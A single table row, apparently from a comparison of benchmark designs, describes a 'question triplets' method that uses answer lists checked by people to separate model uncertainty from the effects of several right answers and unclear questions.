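| Question triplets | Lists of right answers and checks by people | No random outcome | Moderate, because the original questions are public | Model uncertainty, compared with the effects of several right answers and unclear questions |
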